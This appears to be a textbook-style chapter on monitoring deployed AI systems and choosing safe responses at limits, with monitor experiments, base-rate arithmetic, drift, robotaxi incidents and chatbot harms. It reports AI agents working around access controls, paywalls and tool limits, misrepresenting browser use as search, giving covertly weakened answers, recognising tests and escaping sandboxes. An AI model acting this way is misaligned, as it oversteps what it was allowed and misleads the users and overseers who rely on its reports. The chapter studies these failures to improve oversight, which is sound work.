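A *conditions monitor* checks whether the system is inside its written operational design domain (ODD). For the runway detector, it compares the aircraft's position and angles with the permitted ranges. Its rules are explicit, so engineers can verify them and regulators can certify them.

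An *input monitor* looks for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the model's training data. An image may look different because of fog or a faulty camera, or it may contain an object that was not in that data. Nobody can write a rule for every case, so the monitor learns from the training data what a normal input looks like.

A *model monitor* checks for signs that the model itself is wrong. The model's confidence may be low, or its internal signals may differ from those that usually accompany correct answers. Its outputs may also be inconsistent with each other, as when a runway disappears from one image and returns in the next.

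A conditions monitor will miss the dirty lens mentioned earlier. An input monitor may catch it but will accept a sharp, ordinary image that the model misreads. A model monitor might catch that mistake, but it relies on signals from the same model that made it.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) measured how many of a neural network's errors a perfect input monitor would miss. The researchers tested 54 combinations of image collections and neural networks. Some included unfamiliar kinds of object, some blurred or brightened images, and some images altered to fool the network. The researchers knew which images were out of distribution, so they could simulate a monitor that rejected exactly those. In most of the tests with unfamiliar objects, this monitor still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network had made them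 on familiar images. It missed more in the other tests. One of the networks misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had been trained on, and no input monitor would flag those images as unusual.

The simulated monitor also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly. Moderately brightening one set of images lowered the network's accuracy from 94% to 80%. It isn't obvious whether those images count as out of distribution. A monitor that rejected them all would discard four correct classifications for every error it prevented.

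Many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs use the model's own uncertainty or internal features. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that these methods confuse uncertainty with unfamiliarity, and that larger models and more data do not solve the problem. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may be unsure about a dim photograph of a cat but confidently label a frog as a dog. A warning about the dim photograph would still be useful, since the classifier may well get it wrong. This supports Guérin and colleagues' view that researchers should judge monitors by how many of the model's errors they catch. Dario and colleagues accordingly class methods that use the model's internal signals as model monitors, even if their inventors called them something else.

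*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks a landing model's internal features. Researchers first identify the features the model relies on to estimate the aircraft's position. If those features are missing for a new image, the monitor discards the estimate, even when the image looks normal and the model is confident.

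### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested all three kinds on a small object detector that they had trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted the model as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or drew its box too far from the true position, which happened on 20.2% of the images.

The researchers arranged the monitors in series, starting with the conditions monitor. The input monitor came second. It measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, visual complexity and quantity of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The model monitor came last because it needs the model's output. The researchers had recorded the signals in the network's last layer when it made correct detections in training, and drawn boundaries around clusters of those signals. The model monitor rejected any detection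 whose signals fell outside every boundary.

They reported three measures, each as a share of all images. *Safety gain* is the share on which the model was wrong and the monitor rejected the image. *Residual hazard* is the share on which the model was wrong and the monitor accepted the image. The availability cost here is the share on which the model was right but the monitor rejected the image. The last column below is calculated from these results.

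| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the monitors roughly halved the errors that got through, from 20.2% of images to 10.5%. But they also rejected the model's correct output on 31.1% of all images.

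The improvement is smaller than it appears, because the monitors rejected 41% of the images. The model was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have reduced the residual hazard to 12.0%, not much worse than the monitors' 10.5%.

The conditions monitor did hardly better than chance at finding errors, because the model was almost as accurate outside the written conditions (right on 78% of images) as inside them (80%). The monitor is still useful for keeping the system within the conditions its makers have tested, since they could not have known in advance that the model would work well outside them. But the result suggests that these particular boundaries are little help in predicting where this model fails.

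The monitors complemented each other. The residual hazard was 10.5%, close to the 10.0% expected if they had missed errors independently. The language-model judges in Yang's study overlapped far more in the errors they missed. Using different kinds of evidence seems to have worked here, but each monitor alone caught only about a fifth of the errors.

### Noise, fog and blur

Dario and colleagues then corrupted the test images in five ways, at three levels of severity, and left the position data unchanged so that the conditions monitor could not help. The table gives four of the fifteen results, again as shares of all images.

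| Corruption | Model wrong | Errors caught by input monitor | Its availability cost | Errors caught by model monitor | Its availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |

The input monitor caught every error under strong noise by rejecting every image. It also rejected almost every image with mild noise, although the model was still right on two thirds of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruption is rare. Foggy images should be rejected anyway because the ODD excludes fog, and the position check cannot detect it.

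The input monitor largely failed to detect frosted blur, which resembles looking through frosted glass. It rejected about 19% of the blurred images, the same share as when they were clean, so the blur evidently changed the monitor's four measurements very little. A team that had tested the monitor only on noise would have thought it almost perfect.

Under strong noise, the model monitor caught fewer than 6% of the errors and did worse than random rejection. Dario and colleagues explain that a model monitor depends on the processing that the noise disrupts. This monitor may also have had nothing to examine when the model failed to detect any runway. They therefore recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images before using the monitor.

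They conclude that availability is not yet good enough for safety-critical use. Their monitors were deliberately simple and judged each image separately. On a real approach, the camera would take many images of the same runway, so a few scattered rejections might do little harm, but a long run of them would leave the pilots without the system for much of the approach.

### When dangerous cases are rare

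In the runway test, the model was wrong on one image in five. Dangerous cases are usually much rarer in service, so a larger share of alarms will be false even if the monitor is just as accurate.

Take a monitor that catches 99% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, a million conversations include 100 dangerous ones, and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 100 is right. In general, if a share $p$ of cases is dangerous, the monitor catches a share $s$ of them, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then the share of alarms that are right is

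$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

| Harmless conversations flagged | True alarms per million conversations | False alarms per million | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | About 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | About 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | About 1 in 2 |

Catching the one remaining dangerous conversation would barely change these figures, so when danger is rare, developers can make alarms more reliable only by reducing false alarms. They also need to test the monitor on a realistic mix of conversations, because if half the test conversations were dangerous, 99 out of 100 alarms would be correct, and developers might expect the same after release.

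The right cut-off for an alarm therefore depends on how many alarms people can handle as well as how many dangerous cases the monitor misses. The method described earlier for choosing a cut-off with a guarantee limits only the harm the monitor misses, so developers have to count false alarms separately.

A 1% false-alarm rate would produce about a million false alarms a day for the assistant with 100 million daily conversations. If each reviewer works eight hours a day and spends two minutes on each alarm, the company would need about 4,200 reviewers, who would spend nearly all their time on harmless conversations. The reviewers may stop looking closely, like the shop employee with 500 address changes to approve.

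A second automatic check on the flagged conversations, like the stronger classifier described earlier, would greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose it were as accurate as the first check and made its mistakes independently of it, which many similar checks don't. About 19,800 alarms a day would remain, half of them correct, and 83 reviewers could handle them. However, the two checks together would miss about 200 dangerous conversations a day, up from 100.

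Reviewers who check only a monitor's alarms also learn nothing about the cases it misses. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI uses software to check its internal coding agents' work and pass only suspicious interactions to people. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much this system misses on open-ended, real-world traffic. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read about 3 million randomly chosen unflagged conversations without finding a dangerous one to show that fewer than one in a million was dangerous. It is more practical to plant known examples of bad behaviour and count how many the monitor catches, although planted examples may be easier to spot than real ones.

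### Drift across a deployment

Each input may look normal while the overall mix changes. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 academic and industry publications, many of which deal with such changes, known as drift. The assistant that advises parents on children's medicine could experience three sorts:

- *Data drift* is a change in the inputs. In winter, for example, more of the questions might be about babies.
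- *Concept drift* is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. If a regulator lowers the recommended dose of a medicine, an answer that was right yesterday is wrong today.
- *Label drift* is a change in the mix of answers. During an outbreak, "take the child to a doctor" might be the right answer more often.

Concept drift is probably the most dangerous kind for this assistant, because the parents' questions would look the same as before. Monitoring the inputs would not reveal that the dose had changed, so somebody has to follow the regulator's announcements.

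To detect data drift, engineers usually compare recent inputs with older ones. A common measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{old}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x)\right|$$

If 30% of last month's questions were about children under two, and 45% of this month's are, then $D$ is at least 0.15. With 1,000 questions from each month, a $D$ of about 0.06 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with 100,000 from each, 0.006 is enough. If a busy service raised an alarm at every significant difference, it would almost always have an active alarm. Engineers therefore need to decide how large a shift matters, and Naveed and colleagues note that even real shifts may not affect a model's performance.

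Comparing the model's answers with the correct ones is a more direct test, but the correct answers may arrive late or never. After a landing, engineers can compare the runway detector's estimates with the aircraft's recorded position. The online shop may learn weeks later that a refund was fraudulent. The medicine assistant's developers will seldom learn what dose a child took. Nearly half of the publications in the review described monitoring that needs no correct answers. Some methods track the model's confidence, and others compare its answers with those of a second model trained for the same task, though the second model may make the same mistakes.

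Outcomes can also mislead when people act on a model's predictions. Suppose a hospital model warns that 100 patients are about to get worse. Without treatment 80 of them would, but doctors respond to the warnings and prevent it in 60. Only 20 patients get worse, so the model seems to have been wrong about 80. Retraining it on these outcomes could teach it not to warn about patients who need treatment.

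There is little evidence that these methods work in practice. Naveed and colleagues classed only 13% of the publications as evaluations in industry. More than half relied on laboratory tests or similar academic studies, and nearly a quarter had no real evaluation.

NIST's report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) found much the same uncertainty among practitioners. It draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, and describes six things to monitor: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its large-scale effects. Workshop participants said standards were lacking for nearly all of this, including what to do when a monitor finds something, and one asked whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous.

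A company should check a system more often if harm would build up quickly. If a faulty update raised the medicine assistant's overdoses from two a day to 50, about 350 could occur before a weekly check revealed the problem. The company should check within hours of an update, but a monthly check may be enough for slow changes in what parents ask about.

### Sampling conversations

Nobody can read all of an assistant's conversations, and many users would object to the attempt, but developers can have software grade a sample. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last response and has a new model write a replacement. AI graders then count instances of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools, which gives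 a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave. After release, the same graders examine the new model's real conversations so the company can check its forecast.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report forecasts that were wrong by a factor of 1.5 at the median, but one error was much larger. They forecast that "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search, would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4. They later measured it in 35.2 of every 100,000. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. Without measurements after release, OpenAI would not have known that the behaviour was about twenty times more common than forecast.

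When a behaviour is rare, a grader's false flags can outnumber the real cases, as an alarm's can. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 will add about ten false cases per 100,000, several times the 1.7 that OpenAI forecast. OpenAI also warns that its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If an assistant sends 100 million messages a day, a behaviour slightly rarer than that could still occur nearly 500 times a day.

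The sample of about 1.3 million conversations is also incomplete. OpenAI removed identifying information before analysing them and included only users who allow it to use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts and software that other companies build on the models. These exclusions protect privacy, but people may well choose a temporary chat for the subjects where a bad answer would do most harm.

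Removing names doesn't fully protect users. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activities could help outsiders identify its user. Developers can limit what they publish to broad patterns, as Anthropic does with Clio, a tool that summarises how people use its models. But Clio can't show what a user intended, and the less detail a company keeps, the harder it is to investigate a particular case. A developer that releases a model's weights for anyone to download may have no conversations to sample.

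### What to monitor in a general-purpose assistant

An assistant that accepts any question has few written conditions that a monitor can check, apart from things like a user's account type or an agent's spending.

Monitors that flag inputs unlike the training data are poorly suited to catching dangerous requests. Unusual requests are often harmless, such as a poem in a rare dialect, and a dangerous question about poison may resemble thousands of exam questions. Unusual inputs still deserve some attention, since attackers sometimes use strange text to get past safeguards.

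Developers therefore rely mostly on monitoring what the model does. They can examine its answers, its use of tools, its internal signals and the reasoning it writes before answering. The written reasoning can expose a plan that doesn't appear in the final answer, but only while models reason legibly, and OpenAI has already reported a decline in legibility for GPT-6 Astra. Monitoring real use avoids one weakness of artificial tests, which is that models can recognise them. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled only 5.4% of the real ones as tests, but nearly all of the examples from some traditional evaluations.

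Counting bad responses may miss harm that builds up over months or is spread thinly across many people. Rao and colleagues found that practitioners had little insight into who uses AI systems and how those systems change users' behaviour. Surveying users is of limited help, because people tend to ignore surveys unless they are unhappy.

Providers publish some of what they find. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and receiving 35,000 appeals. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans in the second half. The increase could reflect more misuse, more users or better detection, and the totals do not measure how much misuse the company missed. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which European law requires, covers the company's detection systems and reports from users.

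Outsiders can roughly estimate failure rates themselves. OpenAI had five of its models write new responses to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The estimates from these responses were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. Estimates this accurate can reveal a large discrepancy in a company's published rates, although OpenAI cautions that older conversations may not bring out the same failures as current ones. To judge the company's monitors, outsiders would also need to know how many planted cases the monitors caught and how often they flagged harmless conversations.

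## Responding when a limit is reached

When a monitor signals that a system is near a limit, the system or its operators have to respond. The table lists the possible responses, from mildest to strongest, for a car and two of the earlier examples.

| Response | Automated car | Children's medicine assistant | Online shop's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Alerts the driver that rain is affecting a sensor | Reminds the parent that the dose depends on weight | Alerts staff that refunds have reached half the daily total |
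| Slow down or reduce functions | Drives at a lower speed | Shows the official dosing table instead of calculating a dose | Answers questions but issues no refunds |
| Ask a person | Requests confirmation of its route from remote staff | Asks the parent to check the weight they typed | Asks an employee to approve a new address |
| Hand over control | Returns the driving to the driver | Refers the parent to a pharmacist | Passes the conversation to an employee |
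| Stop | Pulls over and parks | Declines to answer | Ends the task |
| Shut down | The operator takes the fleet off the road | The company withdraws the assistant | The company cancels the agent's access to every tool |

The responses are ordered by how much of its job the system stops doing, and a stronger response is not always safer. For example, stopping a car on a railway crossing is a stronger response than slowing down and driving clear of the tracks, but it puts the passengers in far more danger.

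### Choosing a response

The choice depends largely on how much time is left, whether stopping is itself safe, and whether anyone can undo the action.

A car 28 metres from an obstacle has no time to consult anybody, so it has to brake. The shop's agent can usually wait an hour for an employee. Many systems are somewhere in between, and their designers need to calculate how long the system can wait. If a system will breach its limit in $T$ seconds and needs $s$ seconds to reach a safe state by itself, it can wait for a person for at most $T - s$ seconds. A delivery robot that will leave its mapped area in 60 seconds and needs five seconds to stop can wait 55 seconds for an answer. Every request to a person therefore needs a deadline and an automatic response if nobody answers.

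The robot on an empty pavement can stop safely, but the landing aircraft and the drug pump described earlier cannot always do so. Such systems need a way to continue with fewer functions, or somebody ready to take over.

If the monitor might be wrong, it usually makes sense to choose the response that is easiest to correct. Suppose the shop's agent flags an address change on an order as possible theft. If it holds the parcel for a day and the customer did make the change, the kettle arrives a day late, but if it sends the parcel to a thief, the shop will probably never get it back.

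### Handing control to a driver

Hawkins's two routes to a safe state for a car were to hand control back to a driver or to reach a condition of minimum risk. *UN Regulation No. 157*, from UNECE, the United Nations body that runs the main international agreement on vehicle rules, combines them. It covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself on a motorway while the driver does something else. The original version, in force since January 2021, applied at speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment raised the maximum to 130 km/h and, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), added provisions on changing lanes and on the manoeuvre that brings the car to a condition of minimum risk.

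When the car can no longer drive itself, it issues a "transition demand", a signal for the driver to take over. UNECE requires the car to immediately suspend anything else the driver is using its display for, such as watching a film. The warning has to become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver hasn't taken over after at least ten seconds, the car turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally no harder than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, it may start braking at once.

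For events the car can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, the demand has to come early enough for the car to stop before reaching them even if the driver does nothing. With ten seconds of waiting at speed $v$, followed by braking at 4 m/s², the distance needed is

$$d = 10v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 4}$$

| Speed | Distance while waiting | Braking distance | Total | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
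| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 s |

Under the amendment, a car travelling at 130 km/h therefore needs a good map, because it must identify the end of the motorway more than half a kilometre in advance, which is beyond the range of many sensors.

Experiments suggest that ten seconds is enough for most drivers but not all. Eriksson and Stanton, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 miles per hour and asked them to resume control at various points, without any emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and about 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading, and times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car would travel more than 900 metres in 26 seconds, so the slowest drivers need the automatic stop.

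Drivers who have taken back control of the car may not drive it well at first. In *"Take Over!"* (2013), Gold and colleagues compared warnings of five and seven seconds and found that drivers with less time decided faster but generally made worse decisions. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over. A driver could therefore meet the ten-second deadline and still be driving badly half a minute later. Both studies used simulators, and drivers in a real car might be more alert because they could get hurt, or less alert after months without having to take over.

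A car that stops in a motorway lane has reached its minimal risk condition, but another car could still hit it from behind. A car that can change lanes can try to reach the hard shoulder before stopping. This is safer if its sensors still work, but may be more dangerous if it is stopping because a sensor failed.

### When a safe state becomes dangerous

A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so it depends much more on choosing the right way to stop. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit the pedestrian, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' order suspending Cruise's permits.

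Cruise told the federal road safety regulator in its recall report that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, so the car pulled out of traffic instead of staying where it was. Pulling over is the right response after a minor scrape, since it protects the passengers and lets other traffic pass, but it was probably the worst response available with a person under the car.

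The time available and the difficulty of undoing harm were both reasons for the taxi to stay still. Once it had stopped, nothing required it to move within seconds. Blocking a lane did little harm and staff could end the blockage later, but nobody could undo the injuries. If a car has hit something and can't establish what it hit, or where that person or object is now, it should therefore stay where it is until someone checks, unless staying creates a more urgent danger, such as a fire.

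Staying still can also be the wrong response. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo taxis stopping at dark traffic lights with hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of the intersection, where other cars had to swerve around them.

Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from staff before it crosses. On the Saturday of the power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights, according to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The power cut caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

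An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road and 20 staff who each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car makes a request every 100 minutes, and the staff easily handle the total of ten a minute. During a power cut, each moving car makes requests five times as often, or every 20 minutes. Requests then arrive at 50 a minute at first, and the queue grows until about 200 cars, a fifth of the fleet, are blocking the streets, each for about five minutes instead of half a minute.

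An event that makes robotaxis more dependent on remote staff can also stop the cars from reaching them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights. It warns that in an earthquake, flood or fire, hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block emergency vehicles. This is a common-cause failure like those described earlier for layered safeguards.

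As the outage continued, Waymo suspended its service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and park, and then returned them to its depots in waves. Parking was a better safe state than stopping at an intersection, and returning the cars gradually avoided another traffic jam. But the company had to make that choice for the whole fleet, since a single car can't easily detect that hundreds of others have stopped for the same reason.

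Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It is now giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". That should shorten the queue, but the cars will make more decisions without a person checking them. Waymo could judge whether this trade-off is worthwhile by examining how often staff rejected what a car proposed. If they almost never did, the checks added delay but little safety. The company would also need to test the response with the whole fleet, at least in simulation, because the harm from cars waiting at dark lights may not be apparent with only one car.

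### Declining, limited answers and referral

When a chat assistant reaches a limit, its main responses are to decline, give a limited answer, or refer the user to a person. It has more time to respond than a self-driving car, which can also create a hazard by stopping in traffic.

Declining works best when an answer would be dangerous and the user has no urgent need. A limited answer is often better when the user will act anyway. If the medicine assistant can't establish a child's weight, for example, it can show the official dosing table and explain what is missing. Referral suits questions that need an examination or a professional's judgement. It also suits users in danger, whom the assistant can direct to a crisis line. Referral fails if the assistant sends a parent to a closed pharmacy, so the developers have to check that the person or service is available, as they would with remote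 staff for a self-driving car.

A limited answer can mislead users who don't know that it is limited. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, openly switched to a less powerful model for certain requests about cybersecurity and biology. But Fortune (2026) reports that when users asked for help developing advanced AI models, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers without telling them. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as explaining that such requests could speed up AI development, and as saying that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

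That share is small, but it would come to 30,000 of the earlier example's 100 million conversations a day. Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell them that it won't. Anthropic then made the safeguard visible. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reports the company's argument that a hidden safeguard can be much narrower because people find it harder to probe and work around. Anthropic had to widen the visible safeguard and expected more harmless requests to trigger it.

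Anthropic's argument is reasonable about attackers, but a user who mistakes a weakened answer for the assistant's best may build on its mistakes or give up on an approach that would have worked. In medicine, this could injure someone. A parent who doesn't know that an answer is incomplete has no reason to phone a pharmacist. The extra refusals make the assistant less available, but developers can measure and reduce them. The harm from mistakes that users never learn about is much harder to measure.

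### Pausing and undoing an agent's work

An agent can stop between any two actions, but the result may be worse than finishing the task or never starting it. Suppose a shop's agent is replacing a faulty kettle. It cancels the customer's old order, then reaches a limit before placing the new one. The customer now has no kettle on the way and may not know it.

Designers can reduce this problem by arranging the steps so that stopping after any of them is acceptable. The agent could reserve the new kettle first, then confirm the replacement, and cancel the old order last. If it stops after the first step, the reservation expires and the original order is unaffected. If it stops after the second, two kettles are on order and an employee can cancel one of them. The software also needs to record each completed step and how to reverse it, so that an employee can finish or undo the task.

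| Kind of action | Example | Response at a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Looking up an order | Pause, and continue if an employee approves |
| Easy to undo | Reserving a kettle | Pause, then undo it if nobody answers in time |
| Can be undone for a while | Cancelling an order before it reaches the warehouse | Ask immediately, and undo it before the deadline |
| Can't be undone | Sending a customer's details to another company | Ask beforehand, and end the task if nobody answers |

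Developers can also make actions easier to reverse. For example, the software can hold each outgoing message for ten minutes so that an employee can cancel it, or move deleted files to a temporary store so that an employee can restore them. These measures slow the system slightly or use some extra storage, but they give people time to respond to a monitor's alarm.

Sometimes the task should end immediately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for the company's test environments. If a model tries aggressively to probe or escape its environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Pausing would make less sense because the model has already started looking for a way past its limits and might try another when it resumes.

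### When agents work around a limit

All these responses rely on an agent stopping when it meets a restriction. In 2026, several agents instead found another way to finish the task.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites and systems in ways its developers had not intended. In some, it submitted sensitive forms that it should not have. In others, it reached data behind an access control or a fee, got round the limits of one of its own tools, or exploited a basic software flaw. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic informed each agency and briefed the White House. The company judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects, and that the behaviour was much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents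 it had reported in July and September.

According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude went around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as given. The cases Anthropic described in detail arose in ordinary work, such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms, so they are more relevant to most businesses than the earlier incidents, where the models had instructions to attack something.

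Persistence is often useful, but an agent has to distinguish faults from restrictions. If a web page fails to load, the agent should try again or look for the same information elsewhere. If the page requires a payment, someone has decided that people must pay for the information, and the agent should stop and report this. Faults and restrictions can look alike. A website that rejects an agent's tenth request in a minute might be overloaded or enforcing a limit. When the agent can't tell, treating the obstacle as deliberate usually causes only a delay.

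Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, for example by specifying which systems Claude could use and what it could do there. It also acknowledges that people give agents vague tasks every day, so it combines instructions with training and classifiers. Its earlier assessment of the cybersecurity incidents gives another reason not to rely on instructions alone. When Anthropic edited the record of one incident so that it pointed more plainly to real systems, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it recognised that real harm had become more likely. Models did try to stop the task in some of the original incidents, which suggests they could sometimes choose the right response but did not do so reliably.

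Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* would require a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, and to accept being shut down, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026). Microsoft released the 37-page draft in September, and it is meant to guide the company's models from 2027 and keep people in control of them (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

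Unlike many instructions to agents, the rule makes clear which goal comes first. If developers reward a model only for completing tasks, it has an incentive to work around whatever prevents completion. They would also have to reward it for stopping and explaining why. But a model that gets the same reward for every reported failure might learn to give up on difficult tasks it could have completed within the rules, so developers also need to check whether the reported restriction was real.

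Tasks that are impossible to complete without breaking a rule can be used to test whether an agent stops when it reaches a limit. By the rule of three, an agent that stops correctly in all 3,000 independent tasks of this kind probably works around a restriction less than once in 1,000 such tasks. If a business gives it 100,000 tasks a day and 2% of them involve a restriction, it could work around an average of up to two restrictions a day. The test tasks also have to resemble real work closely enough that the agent doesn't recognise them as tests.

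A written rule can't replace a guard outside the model. The shop's payment system refuses a refund above the limit whether or not the agent accepts the refusal. The guard can also count an agent's attempts after a refusal, and suspend the agent if it tries the same thing another way. To shut the agent down completely, the shop has to revoke the agent's passwords and access keys, cancel its scheduled tasks and stop any other agents it has started, because some of these may stay active after the conversation is closed.

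Anthropic applied a stronger response to its own work after the October cases. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations until it has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. Evaluations without the live web are less realistic, but the company can restore access later, and until then its tests can't submit another form to a government website.

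## Protecting the users of chat assistants and companions

Developers' safeguards protect other people when a user asks a chat assistant how to make a weapon, but in many other conversations the user is the person most at risk. This is especially true of conversations with companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant, but many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT in the same way. In a 2026 survey of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot (Insurance Journal, *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows*, 2026).

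### The main hazards

The most serious hazard is that an assistant encourages a user to self-harm. An assistant trained to be agreeable may treat a user's hopelessness as reasonable, or discourage the user from telling anyone about it. The family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, allege that ChatGPT steered him away from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

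An assistant can also reinforce delusions, which are false beliefs held despite clear evidence against them. If someone believes that strangers are sending them coded messages, their friends may disagree while the assistant treats the idea as plausible and adds to it. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

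Emotional dependence is harder to define, because talking to a chatbot every day may do a person no harm. OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Minors face the same hazards as adults, as well as content unsuitable for their age. In 2025 Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, called companion chatbots unsuitable for minors for reasons that included dangerous advice and "explicit sexual role-play" (reported in The Star's *A third of teens prefer AI 'companions' to people, survey shows* (2025)).

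Confident but false advice can harm even users who are not in distress. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a pastor's allegation that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. No court has yet established the facts of these cases.

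### Why harm builds up over long conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after a message that expressed romantic interest or friendship. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

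The researchers sought out people who had come to harm, so these figures don't show how often ordinary conversations go this way. The study also can't establish whether the affection prolonged the conversations or whether people who were already deeply involved prompted more of it.

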